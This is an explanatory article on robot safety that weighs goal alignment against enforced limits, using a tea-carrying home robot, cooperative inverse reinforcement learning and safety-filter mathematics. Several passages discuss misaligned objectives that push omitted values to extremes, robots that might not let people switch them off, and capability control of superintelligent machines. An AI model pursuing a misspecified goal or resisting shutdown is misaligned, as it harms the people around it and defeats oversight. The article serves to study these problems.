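# Value alignment and control as ways to keep robots safe

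## Goals and limits: two ways to make a robot safe

Robot safety is the field concerned with keeping robots from injuring people and damaging their surroundings. For most of its history, those robots were factory arms, and safety meant keeping people out of their reach. Most robots are still of that kind. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, largely single-purpose machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars. General-purpose robots are fewer, but their numbers are growing. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and are projected to ship around 82,000 in 2026. Developers want these robots in hospitals, care homes and kitchens, where they would work close to people and even a low error rate could be dangerous. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of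 the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

A builder can try to make such a robot safe in two ways. The first, which researchers call *value alignment*, is to give the robot goals that match what the people around it want. The second, called *control* here, is to set limits on the robot's behaviour and enforce them whatever its goals turn out to be.

### A robot carrying tea

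A home robot with a wheeled base and one arm might carry a mug of hot tea from the counter to a woman at the kitchen table while her toddler plays on the floor.

The robot's *policy* is the rule or trained model that turns what it senses, such as camera images and joint readings, into what it does, such as turning its wheels and moving its arm, many times a second. Its *objective* is what the builders designed or trained the policy to achieve. They often write it as a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, for example by giving 20 points when the mug stands in front of the woman and subtracting one point for every second the trip takes. The *state* is the set of facts about the robot and its surroundings that affect what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, the tilt of the mug, and where the child is. The *failure set* is the set of states that must never occur. Here it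 might contain every state in which the robot presses on a person with more than a certain force or tea spills within a metre of anyone. A *constraint* is a requirement that the state must always meet, in this case that it stay out of the failure set.

To meet the constraint, the robot must look ahead. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second and cannot brake harder than 1 metre per second squared without spilling. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or half a metre. If the toddler sits 40 centimetres ahead, the robot has not yet touched anyone or spilled anything, but it will either hit her or drench her. At half the speed, the stopping distance falls to 12.5 centimetres, and the robot can stop in time from the same position. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, therefore distinguish the states outside the failure set from the *safe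 set*, the states from which the robot can still avoid failure for ever. Formally, a safe set does not overlap the failure set, and some policy can keep the robot inside it at every step. Because of the second property, an engineer can check one step at a time and still draw a conclusion about all later steps.

The same kitchen can go right or wrong in four ways.

1. **Right goal, working limits.** The toddler crawls into the robot's path. The robot slows, waits and goes round her, and the woman gets her tea a few seconds late.
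2. **Right goal, misread sensor.** Sunlight on the floor washes out the depth camera, and the robot's estimate of the state shows an empty path. The objective is sound, and the robot would steer round the child if she appeared in the estimate. It drives into her. A limit that depended on the same camera would have let the movement through too, whereas a bumper switch that cuts the motors on contact would at least have ended the push.
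3. **Working limits, wrong goal.** The builders rewarded delivery into any open hand near the table, because every hand in their training examples belonged to an adult. The toddler holds up her hands. The robot approaches slowly, keeps the mug level, presses on nobody, and lets go. It has broken none of its limits, and the child is holding a mug of scalding tea.
4. **Wrong goal, no working limits.** A robot rewarded only for speed, with its checks out of order, cuts across the kitchen, slops tea on the floor and hits the child on the way.

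The handover in the third case is a problem of what Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call semantic safety, which depends on what things are and mean as well as on where they are. One of their examples is a robot handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A builder could fix the handover by training the robot to understand that the woman wants the tea and does not want her child to have it, or by adding a limit that forbids placing a hot drink within a toddler's reach. Both fixes work in this kitchen. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which still works when there are thousands of such cases and nobody has thought of most of them.

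### Values, needs and one formula

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) distinguishes between people's *values* and their *needs*. Values enter the machine's decision problem as the objective to maximise. Needs, whose violation does unacceptable and often irreparable damage, enter as constraints that must always hold. For a robot carrying a hot drink, a quick delivery and a full mug are values, while avoiding scalding anyone is a need. The paper defines safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs.

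The two fit into one problem. Hsu and colleagues state it as minimising a cost under a safety condition; with a reward in place of the cost, it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T} r(x_k, u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_k \notin F \;\text{ for all } k \ge 0$$

Here π is the policy, x_k the state at time step k, u_k the action the policy chooses in that state, r the reward function, T the end of the task, and F the failure set. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that never enter the failure set. The next state also depends on things the robot does not choose, such as a slippery tile or the toddler's next move, which engineers call disturbances. In the strict version of the constraint, the state must stay out of F for every disturbance within stated bounds. In the probabilistic version, it must stay out with probability at least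 1 − δ, for a small δ. Hsu and colleagues think the probabilistic version suits a robot vacuum cleaner, whose rare failures do little harm, but they are warier of using it for cars, where a crash judged improbable may be the event that matters. In both versions, the guarantee holds only within an *operational design domain*, the conditions and assumptions under which the builder claims the robot is safe, such as a dry floor and people who move no faster than a run.

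If the builders drop the constraint and put everything in the reward, the robot can trade safety for speed. Suppose the tea robot loses 100 points for hitting someone and one point per second of delay. A short cut past the toddler that adds a 1% chance of a collision loses the robot one point on average, so if it saves two seconds, the robot gains by taking it. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the robot will still accept any added risk below one in 5,000 to save two seconds. A constraint prevents this trade, because even the probabilistic version fixes the tolerated risk in advance, whatever the reward. A defender of value alignment can answer that people make the same trade whenever they carry tea through a room with a child in it, and that the fault lies in the number 100, which doesn't reflect how bad anyone really thinks it is to burn a child. That seems right, but the builder still has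 to find the correct number for every harm.

The constraint also has a weakness, because somebody has to supply F. Bajcsy and Fisac separate two failure sets. One contains the states that really do violate a critical need, which in their examples include financial ruin and psychological harm as well as collisions. The other contains the states that the machine assesses as possible failures, and a practical system can enforce only this one. The gap between them accounts for two of the accidents in the kitchen. When the robot handed over the mug, its failure set didn't include a toddler holding scalding tea. When the camera misread the floor, the robot had an adequate list of failures but was wrong about the state of the room. To narrow the gap, Bajcsy and Fisac would draw limits from rules set at the factory, common sense extracted from large trained models, what a user says outright (an allergy,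 for instance) and what the machine can learn about a user over time. The last source has the machine learn about a person much as an alignment researcher would want it to.

Writing a constraint into the problem also does not mean that a trained policy will obey it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises this problem in connection with moral rights, which philosophers have described as side-constraints on the pursuit of good results. Gabriel observes that constrained optimisation, perhaps the most promising technical counterpart, requires people to specify the constraints fully in advance and tends to satisfy them only approximately. This is more of a problem for limits that a policy learns in training than for a *safety filter*, a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones.

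The objective cannot be dropped either. As Bajcsy and Fisac point out, a system that nobody turns on causes no failures.

### From the factory fence to the value-alignment problem

Limits came first because early industrial robots had no objectives in any meaningful sense. They repeated a programmed path, and the danger was that someone might be in it. In January 1979, Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence instead of opening it, which would have cut the robot's power. The arm killed him while colleagues looked on, not knowing how to switch it off, as Posch recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026).

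A third death, in the United States in July 1984, led NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety research, to issue the alert *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). A hydraulic robot had pinned a die-cast operator against a steel safety pole. The man had fifteen years' experience in die-casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. The back end of the robot caught him outside the arm's working zone, in a spot he apparently thought was safe, so in the terms of the formula his failure set was too small.

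The institute recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when they open, backed up by motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors that stop it when a worker crosses the barrier. ISHN's *How to work safely with robots circa 1984* reprints this advice. A US national standard followed in 1986, and by 1992 there was an international one, ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992). Its general design requirements begin with "failure to safety", the principle that a fault should leave the machine in a harmless condition. The international standard, revised in 2025, is still the main one.

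A fence works the same way whatever program the robot is running, but only while people and robot stay apart. In *Working with robots*, Etherton and Collins examined two American deaths and found that both victims had entered the guarded area while the robot was running automatically. A tea robot cannot do its job from behind a fence. Modern control methods therefore move the boundary from the factory floor into the robot's software, where it becomes the edge of the safe set.

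Concern with goals has a separate origin in the work of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed programs that learned to beat their programmers at checkers, and compared such machines to the magic of fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better make certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

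Later writers often quote that sentence, and its opening condition deserves as much attention as its end. Wiener asked for the right purpose in cases where the action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to step in. A wrong purpose does less damage when people can intervene in time. Robots act in both kinds of situation. A person can halt a slow vacuum cleaner heading for the stairs, but a mug that tips off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, too soon for a stop button to help.

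Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned Wiener's warning into a research programme. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the most likely source of trouble with very capable machines is a failure of value alignment, in which people give them objectives that match their own imperfectly, perhaps without noticing. His argument is mainly about superintelligence, but in an essay for Edge he says alignment also matters sooner, because household robots and self-driving cars will have to share many human values. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he uses "value" to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise", rather than a moral code. The tea robot therefore needs to know how much the woman minds waiting and how much more she minds a burned child, but it needs no theory of ethics. Russell would have it infer these preferences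 from watching people. The alternative is to devise provably enforceable restrictions on a superintelligent machine, which Russell compares to writing tax law without loopholes for superintelligent tax evaders.

Alignment also needs a target, and Gabriel shows that there are several. A machine could follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or some wider set of values, and these can easily conflict. If the woman says "give it to whoever's nearest" without having seen the toddler move, a robot aligned with her instructions hands the toddler the tea, but one aligned with her intentions does not.

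The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the two traditions in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling them *capability control* and *motivation selection*. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* explains that capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection influences what it wants to do. The two can overlap. John Danaher's commentary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), describes a method of motivation selection called domesticity, in which designers give a machine the goal of acting only on a small scale and within a narrow context. This goal also serves as a limit, but Danaher notes that the machine's understanding of a small, contained impact has to match ours.

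### What "control" means, and where people disagree

Different fields use the word "control" for different things. Engineers use it for any method of steering a machine, including the loop that keeps the mug level. In writing about superintelligence, "the control problem" often means the whole problem of keeping such a machine safe. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gathers more than thirty definitions of it and of related terms, and some of them amount to giving the machine friendly goals, which is alignment. Researchers who study language models also use the word for guarding against a model that works against its overseers. For the tea robot, control means keeping behaviour within set limits, whether the threat to those limits is a bad objective, a badly trained policy or bad luck. This is narrower than the engineering sense and wider than the language-model sense. It also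 differs slightly from Bostrom's capability control, since a safety filter can leave a robot's strength and speed intact and block only the actions that would take it out of the safe set.

Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. That judgement concerns machines cleverer than the people who confine them. It does not apply to a robot arm behind a light curtain, and it is debatable how far it applies to a home robot that runs on a large trained model.

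People who work on robot safety lean towards one of three positions. Some, like Russell, put goals first. They expect any list of limits to miss some harms, and they count on the robot to avoid those harms by pursuing what people want. Others put limits first and want a guarantee that holds for any policy, good or bad, as long as the stated assumptions hold. Sinha and colleagues argue for combining the two. They treat safety as a design problem at every stage of a robot's life, from choosing training data through alignment to the checks that run once the robot is at work.

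The choice between these positions depends on five questions. Can anyone write limits that cover everything a robot in a kitchen must not do? Which protections still work when a camera error gives the robot a wrong picture of the room, or when a person tries to misdirect it? How much useful work do the limits prevent? Will a robot pursuing a goal let someone stop it? How much can its builders demonstrate about its goals or limits before it goes into a home?

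## The case for aligning the robot's goals

People who prioritise aligning a robot's goals start with how an optimiser treats things its objective leaves out. Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, then in Russell's words "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

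The tea robot's reward depends on delivery and delay but not on the laptop on the table, so a route that saves half a second by swinging the mug over the keyboard scores better than one that goes around it. A clumsy robot may never find that route, but a more capable one will, along with others its builders never imagined. Supporters of alignment therefore expect the problem to grow as robots improve. They doubt that a list of limits can keep up, because each entry covers a harm that somebody has already thought of. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to clean the kitchen and expects, without saying so, that it will not mix bleach with ammonia. A limit against that mixture has to be written by someone who has thought of the danger, whereas a robot that knew some chemistry and had the user's health in its objective would avoid the mixture without such a limit.

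Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalized this worry as a theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. In one of their examples, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system whose objective contains only revenue and engagement will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. If it started with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being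 at 6 each, it would more than double its own score while cutting the designer's utility from 18 to 14.1.

As long as an omitted attribute is above its lowest possible value, the robot can score higher by reducing it slightly to increase an attribute in its objective. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, roughly when no gain in other attributes could make up for an unlimited loss in one, and when the omitted attribute can decrease far enough.

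The theorem assumes a robot that keeps optimising indefinitely, and a tea robot that puts down the mug and stops does much less damage. The part about how far an attribute can fall also matters for the dispute with control, because a limit can keep an attribute from falling below a set level. Limits on everything people care about would prevent the collapse, but anyone who could list all those attributes could have put them in the objective to begin with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour having the person keep revising the objective as the world changes, which requires a robot that does not treat its current objective as final.

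### One reward, known only to the human

Russell proposes three principles for such a machine. Its only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed these ideas as a game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function by watching somebody act, on the assumption that the person acts well by its standard. The cooperative version makes the person and the robot two players with the same payoff:

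$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

S is the set of world states, and A^H and A^R are the actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state. The reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) depends on a parameter θ, drawn from the set Θ, which encodes what the human cares about. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, and γ discounts later rewards. At the start, only the human observes θ. At every step, both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward.

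The human "knows" θ only in a weak sense. Russell compares this to how people can tell "cat" from "cut" by ear without being able to write down the rule. In the game, the robot aims to serve the human's preferences, and it gets better at this as it learns what they are. It does not take on those preferences itself, whereas a robot that watched the woman make tea and copied her reward function would want tea for itself.

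Uncertainty about θ would make no difference if the robot could never learn more. It would simply act on the average of the possible rewards. It matters because the human's actions carry information. Suppose the robot's shortest path takes the mug over the woman's laptop, and the robot gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that she wants tea kept away from it. She pushes the arm aside. A push like this has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, since people sometimes bump into robots. By Bayes' rule:

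$$P(\text{keep away} \mid \text{push}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

A second, independent push would raise the probability that she minds to 0.95. Suppose the robot loses 3 points for the three seconds it takes to go round the laptop, and 10 points for carrying tea over it if she minds. Before any push, the short path has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the robot takes it. After one push, the expected loss is 6.9 points, so the robot goes round.

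With the same numbers, the robot gains by asking. If it doesn't ask, the short path beats the detour by one point on average. If it asks first and gets a true answer, it can save the three seconds in the 80% of cases where she doesn't mind and take the detour in the rest. This beats always taking the detour by 2.4 points on average, so asking is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 1.4 points. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by asking, and would treat her hand as an obstacle. By the same reasoning, an uncertain robot in the off-switch game, a related model, has a reason to let a person switch it off.

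### Why people teach and robots should expect it

The human also benefits, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a toy game about office supplies. The human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

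A human with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more. If she acts only for her own immediate reward, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. A robot that assumes she is doing this concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own immediate reward falls by 0.02, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more to her. The best human policy in this game is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

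Performing a task as well as possible is not necessarily the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning to move around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In an expert demonstration, the demonstrator went straight to the most valuable square and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. In an instructive demonstration, the demonstrator also visited the other valuable areas, and robots that learned from instructive demonstrations did better on every measure.

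Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only private information, so a solver can treat the pair as a single planner, and the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

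The 2016 solution also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan before the game begins, which is unrealistic for household robots. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces that assumption with a model from cognitive science, in which people choose their actions partly to inform an observer, and the observer interprets them accordingly. The human picks action a^H with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value the pair can expect after that action, including its effect on what the robot infers. The coefficient β measures how reliably the human picks good actions. The robot multiplies its probability for each θ by the probability of the human's action under that θ, as in the laptop example.

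One of their simulated scenarios has a human who wants soup and a robot that starts out expecting salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that interprets her actions literally, as if she believed it already knew the recipe, does not work out what she wants. A "pragmatic" robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right dish this often:

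| Simulated human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These humans were simulated using the same model of behaviour that the pragmatic robot assumed, so the table shows the benefit when the robot's model of the person is right. Even then, more than one convention may work. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person and a robot could settle on a red button meaning "fetch the blue object", and the mathematics doesn't rule this out.

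### Caution where the designer never looked

A builder who writes a reward function is also giving evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote, w* for the weights she really intends and M̃ for the training environment, then:

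$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here ξ is a path that the robot would take in training if it followed the written reward, φ(ξ) lists the features of that path, such as time spent on grass, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. If two candidate rewards score everything that happened in training the same way, the written reward gives no evidence for one over the other, and the robot stays uncertain between them.

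In the case of the toddler who held up her hands for the mug, the builders' examples contained only adults, so they fit "any hand" and "any adult's hand" equally well. The robot draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample, so it does not give the child the tea. It needs a feature that distinguishes a toddler's hand from an adult's, but nobody has to tell it that the difference matters.

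The 2017 experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map added 5% lava, which the written reward did not mention. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. The cautious robot avoided it reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also did well when it saw only 50 raw numbers for each square and the reward depended directly on those numbers. Both robots did noticeably worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because the training behaviour now depended on the classifier's labels instead of directly on the raw numbers. It had to find a reward that matched this behaviour and work out how uncertain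 to be about that reward. This result is discouraging for any robot whose vision system sorts objects into known categories before it plans.

Worst-case planning also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as the lava. They expect that having the robot ask its designer follow-up questions would help. A home always has something unfamiliar in it, so the robot would get very little done there unless it asked good questions.

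### Learning from a push on a real arm

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and then goes back to its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treated the push as information instead. In their model the person's reward is

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_r, u_h) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

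where x is the state, u_r and u_h are the efforts of the robot and the human, and φ lists task features such as the height of the cup. The last term means that pushing costs the person effort, which is why a push suggests that something is wrong. The robot works out how the push would change its path, shifts the weights θ towards the changed path, and plans the rest of the movement again.

Ten people tried this with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. The learning arm did the tasks better than the spring-like arm and needed less force and time from participants. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the spring-like arm. They did not find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9), which matters for anyone standing next to it. The experimenters chose the goals, each of which could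 be expressed with one weight, and showed participants the correct path beforehand. So the study tested whether a robot could recover a simple goal from pushes, not whether it could discover what people privately want.

Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot may learn that she likes tilted cups. Losey and colleagues reduced this problem by updating only the feature that the push changed most. With a simulated clumsy human, the number of time steps that needed correction fell from 5.24 to 3.56. In a second study with twelve people, the method did better when both the angle and the height were wrong, but it learned the height less accurately when only the height was wrong. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot interpret several pushes together, because the connections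 between them carry information that no single push does.

### Goals in large trained models

All these methods need a designer to supply a short list of features or candidate goals. Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and nobody writes such a list for it. Developers usually train it on demonstrations, in which people perform the task, often by steering the robot themselves. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each action they took.

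Demonstrations and stated preferences can work well for a narrow job. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, Karnan (2024) taught mobile robots to imitate human navigation and to follow an operator's ranking of surfaces, such as sidewalk over grass over bushes. The operator could change the ranking without retraining the part of the system that recognises terrain. A person had to intervene twice on a three-mile outdoor trail.

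Imitation alone has an obvious weakness, though. Demonstrators may have been hurrying, or taking care, or saving effort, and the data do not record which. If they only ever succeeded, the model also sees no examples of what to avoid. Preference training tries to fix this by comparing better attempts with worse ones. An early example for robots is Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, who started from OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

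1. The robot attempts a range of tasks.
2. A vision-language model divides each task into stages, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage to suit a stated aim, such as safety.
3. The system scores each attempt by these costs, by whether the robot completed the task, and by how probable the attempt was under the robot's own policy.
4. Training pairs the best attempts with the worst and makes the better one in each pair relatively more likely.

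The last step minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters, π_θ is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the policy before preference training. The better and worse attempts are ζ_w and ζ_l, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the worse attempt to the better one.

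Over 300 trials on real robots, Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded 50.3% of the time, against 32.3% for the same model trained by imitation alone. When they made safety the aim, collisions fell by 37%, so nearly two-thirds remained. The method is called preference alignment, but no person ranked the robot's attempts. A user supplied the word "safety", and a language model defined it for each task. Training this way requires much less human work, but the robot's objective is only as good as the language model's definition of safety. A later method, SafeVLA, adds explicit constraints to the training of such models, so it belongs with attempts to combine alignment and control.

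In 2026, Sinha and colleagues judged this stage of training to be "far less developed" for robots than for language models. Real-world trials are expensive and dangerous, and they seldom include the rare events that matter most. A large model can also plan the right action but carry it out badly. In one of their examples, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips in its grip.

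### Inconsistent people and missing hypotheses

Russell concedes that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values. For example, somebody who loses at chess did not want to lose. The usual reply is to build the errors into the model, as the coefficient β does, but this works only for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If the woman always underestimates how hot the tea is, each correction she makes will leave the robot more confident in the wrong goal. Russell answers that robots will need much better models of human thinking, but these still have to be developed and cannot make a robot on sale today safe.

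A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion when a person does not react. With the numbers used above, a robot that carries tea over the laptop and feels no push should lower its probability that she minds from 0.2 to less than 0.03. That is correct if she was watching, but if she was looking at her phone, the lack of a push is not evidence that she doesn't mind. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, note that most methods ignore the possibility that people give wrong safety signals, and that a robot may have to balance the values of several people who disagree.

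A more serious problem occurs when the robot's hypotheses don't include the true goal. Bayes' rule divides probability among the available hypotheses, even if all of them are wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the robot estimate β along with the goal. If a person's behaviour looks close to random under every hypothesis, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand the person and lowers its confidence in all the hypotheses.

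We can roughly apply this to the laptop example. Suppose the robot keeps a probability of 0.2 for "keep tea away from the laptop", assigns another 0.2 to "she cares about something I have no feature for", and leaves 0.6 for "she has no objection". If a push is 0.9 likely under either of the first two, the probability of the laptop explanation after a push is 0.43 instead of 0.69. The probability of the unknown reason is also 0.43, so it makes sense for the robot to ask her.

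Bobu and colleagues tested their method with twelve people who guided a robot arm carrying coffee from a shelf to a table, with a laptop in between. When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, for which the robot had a feature, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence correctly stayed low. But when people started from a different position, some paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. From a single such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations lowered its confidence again.

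For pushes, the method multiplies each change in the weights by the probability that the push concerns something the robot can represent:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, p\,(\Phi_D - \Phi_R)$$

Here θ̂ holds the estimated cost weights, α sets the step size, Φ_D and Φ_R are the features of the path after and before the push, and p is that probability. If p is close to zero, the robot keeps its old objective. This prevents it from learning something false, but a robot that was carrying hot coffee too close to someone will keep doing so unless it also stops or asks. Bobu and colleagues say that their method does not let a robot learn a goal it cannot represent. They also expect that, as robots consider more hypotheses, it will become easier to mistake a missing goal for a little noise.

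Finally, a learned objective doesn't guarantee that any single action will be safe. Suppose the woman is in a hurry, so the penalty for the detour is 7 points instead of 3. After one push, the expected penalty for carrying tea over the laptop is 6.9 points. The robot will therefore carry the mug over the keyboard immediately after she has pushed it away, without making any error in its reasoning. Planning for the worst case would prevent this, but only for harms that appear in at least one of the robot's hypotheses.

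When Russell calls a machine "provably beneficial", he means that people can expect to do better with it than without it. In some simple cases, he and his colleagues can prove this whatever the person's preferences are. The guarantee is about averages, so the machine may still occasionally injure someone. Supporters of alignment can accept this and still put the robot's goals ahead of limits on its behavior, because limits give no guarantee against harms that nobody listed.

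## The case for constraining the robot's behaviour

Control engineers who put limits first do so because nobody can be sure what a robot's policy will do. The policy may be a large trained model that no one fully understands, its makers may have just updated it after a week of testing, or an intruder may have tampered with it. If the robot's safety depends only on its having the right goal, any of these could make it unsafe. The engineers want a guarantee that covers every possible policy, including a wrong, untested or compromised one, so they give the job of preventing harm to a separate and much simpler component.

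Other machines are already made safe by constraints. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a pump that lets surgical patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can certify the patient, who may be confused or in agony, so the manufacturer has to make the whole system safe however often the patient presses, for instance by capping the hourly dose. An engineer who adds limits to a robot likewise treats its policy as a component that can't be certified, and tries to keep the robot safe whatever the policy chooses.

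This approach also saves work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that checking the safety component gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the policy changes. This matters for robots that run on trained models, because developers update such models far faster than anyone could recertify the whole machine. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) says that the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe) should be about the gate that checks actions, so that developers can retrain or replace whatever generates them.

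### When it is already too late to stop

A gate that checked only an instant ahead could not give this guarantee, because the robot might already be unable to stop in time, as the tea robot was when it got too close to the toddler. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a car approaches stopped traffic. If it is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop. If the last car in the queue is 70 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the approaching car will hit it at about 28 kilometres per hour even with the brakes fully on. Hobbs and colleagues call such states inevitable collision states.

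A safe set excludes every state from which failure is unavoidable, but it may also exclude many states from which the robot could stay safe. For example, the set of all states in which the robot stands still, clear of every obstacle, is a valid safe set, but a robot confined to it would never move. Engineers would like the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which some policy could avoid failure forever.

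To find it, they replace the yes-or-no question of whether the robot will fail with the question of how close it will come. Let g(x) be a margin, such as the distance in metres to the nearest person, which is negative when the state x is in the failure set F. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always takes the best action and the disturbances w always do their worst:

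$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\,\min_{k\ge 0}\; g(x_k), \qquad \Omega^* = \{x : V(x)\ge 0\}$$

Here x_k is the state k steps after x, π is the policy, and Ω* is the maximal safe set. If V is 0.3 metres, the robot can always stay at least 30 centimetres away. If V is negative, an unlucky sequence of events within the stated bounds can force a failure whatever the robot does.

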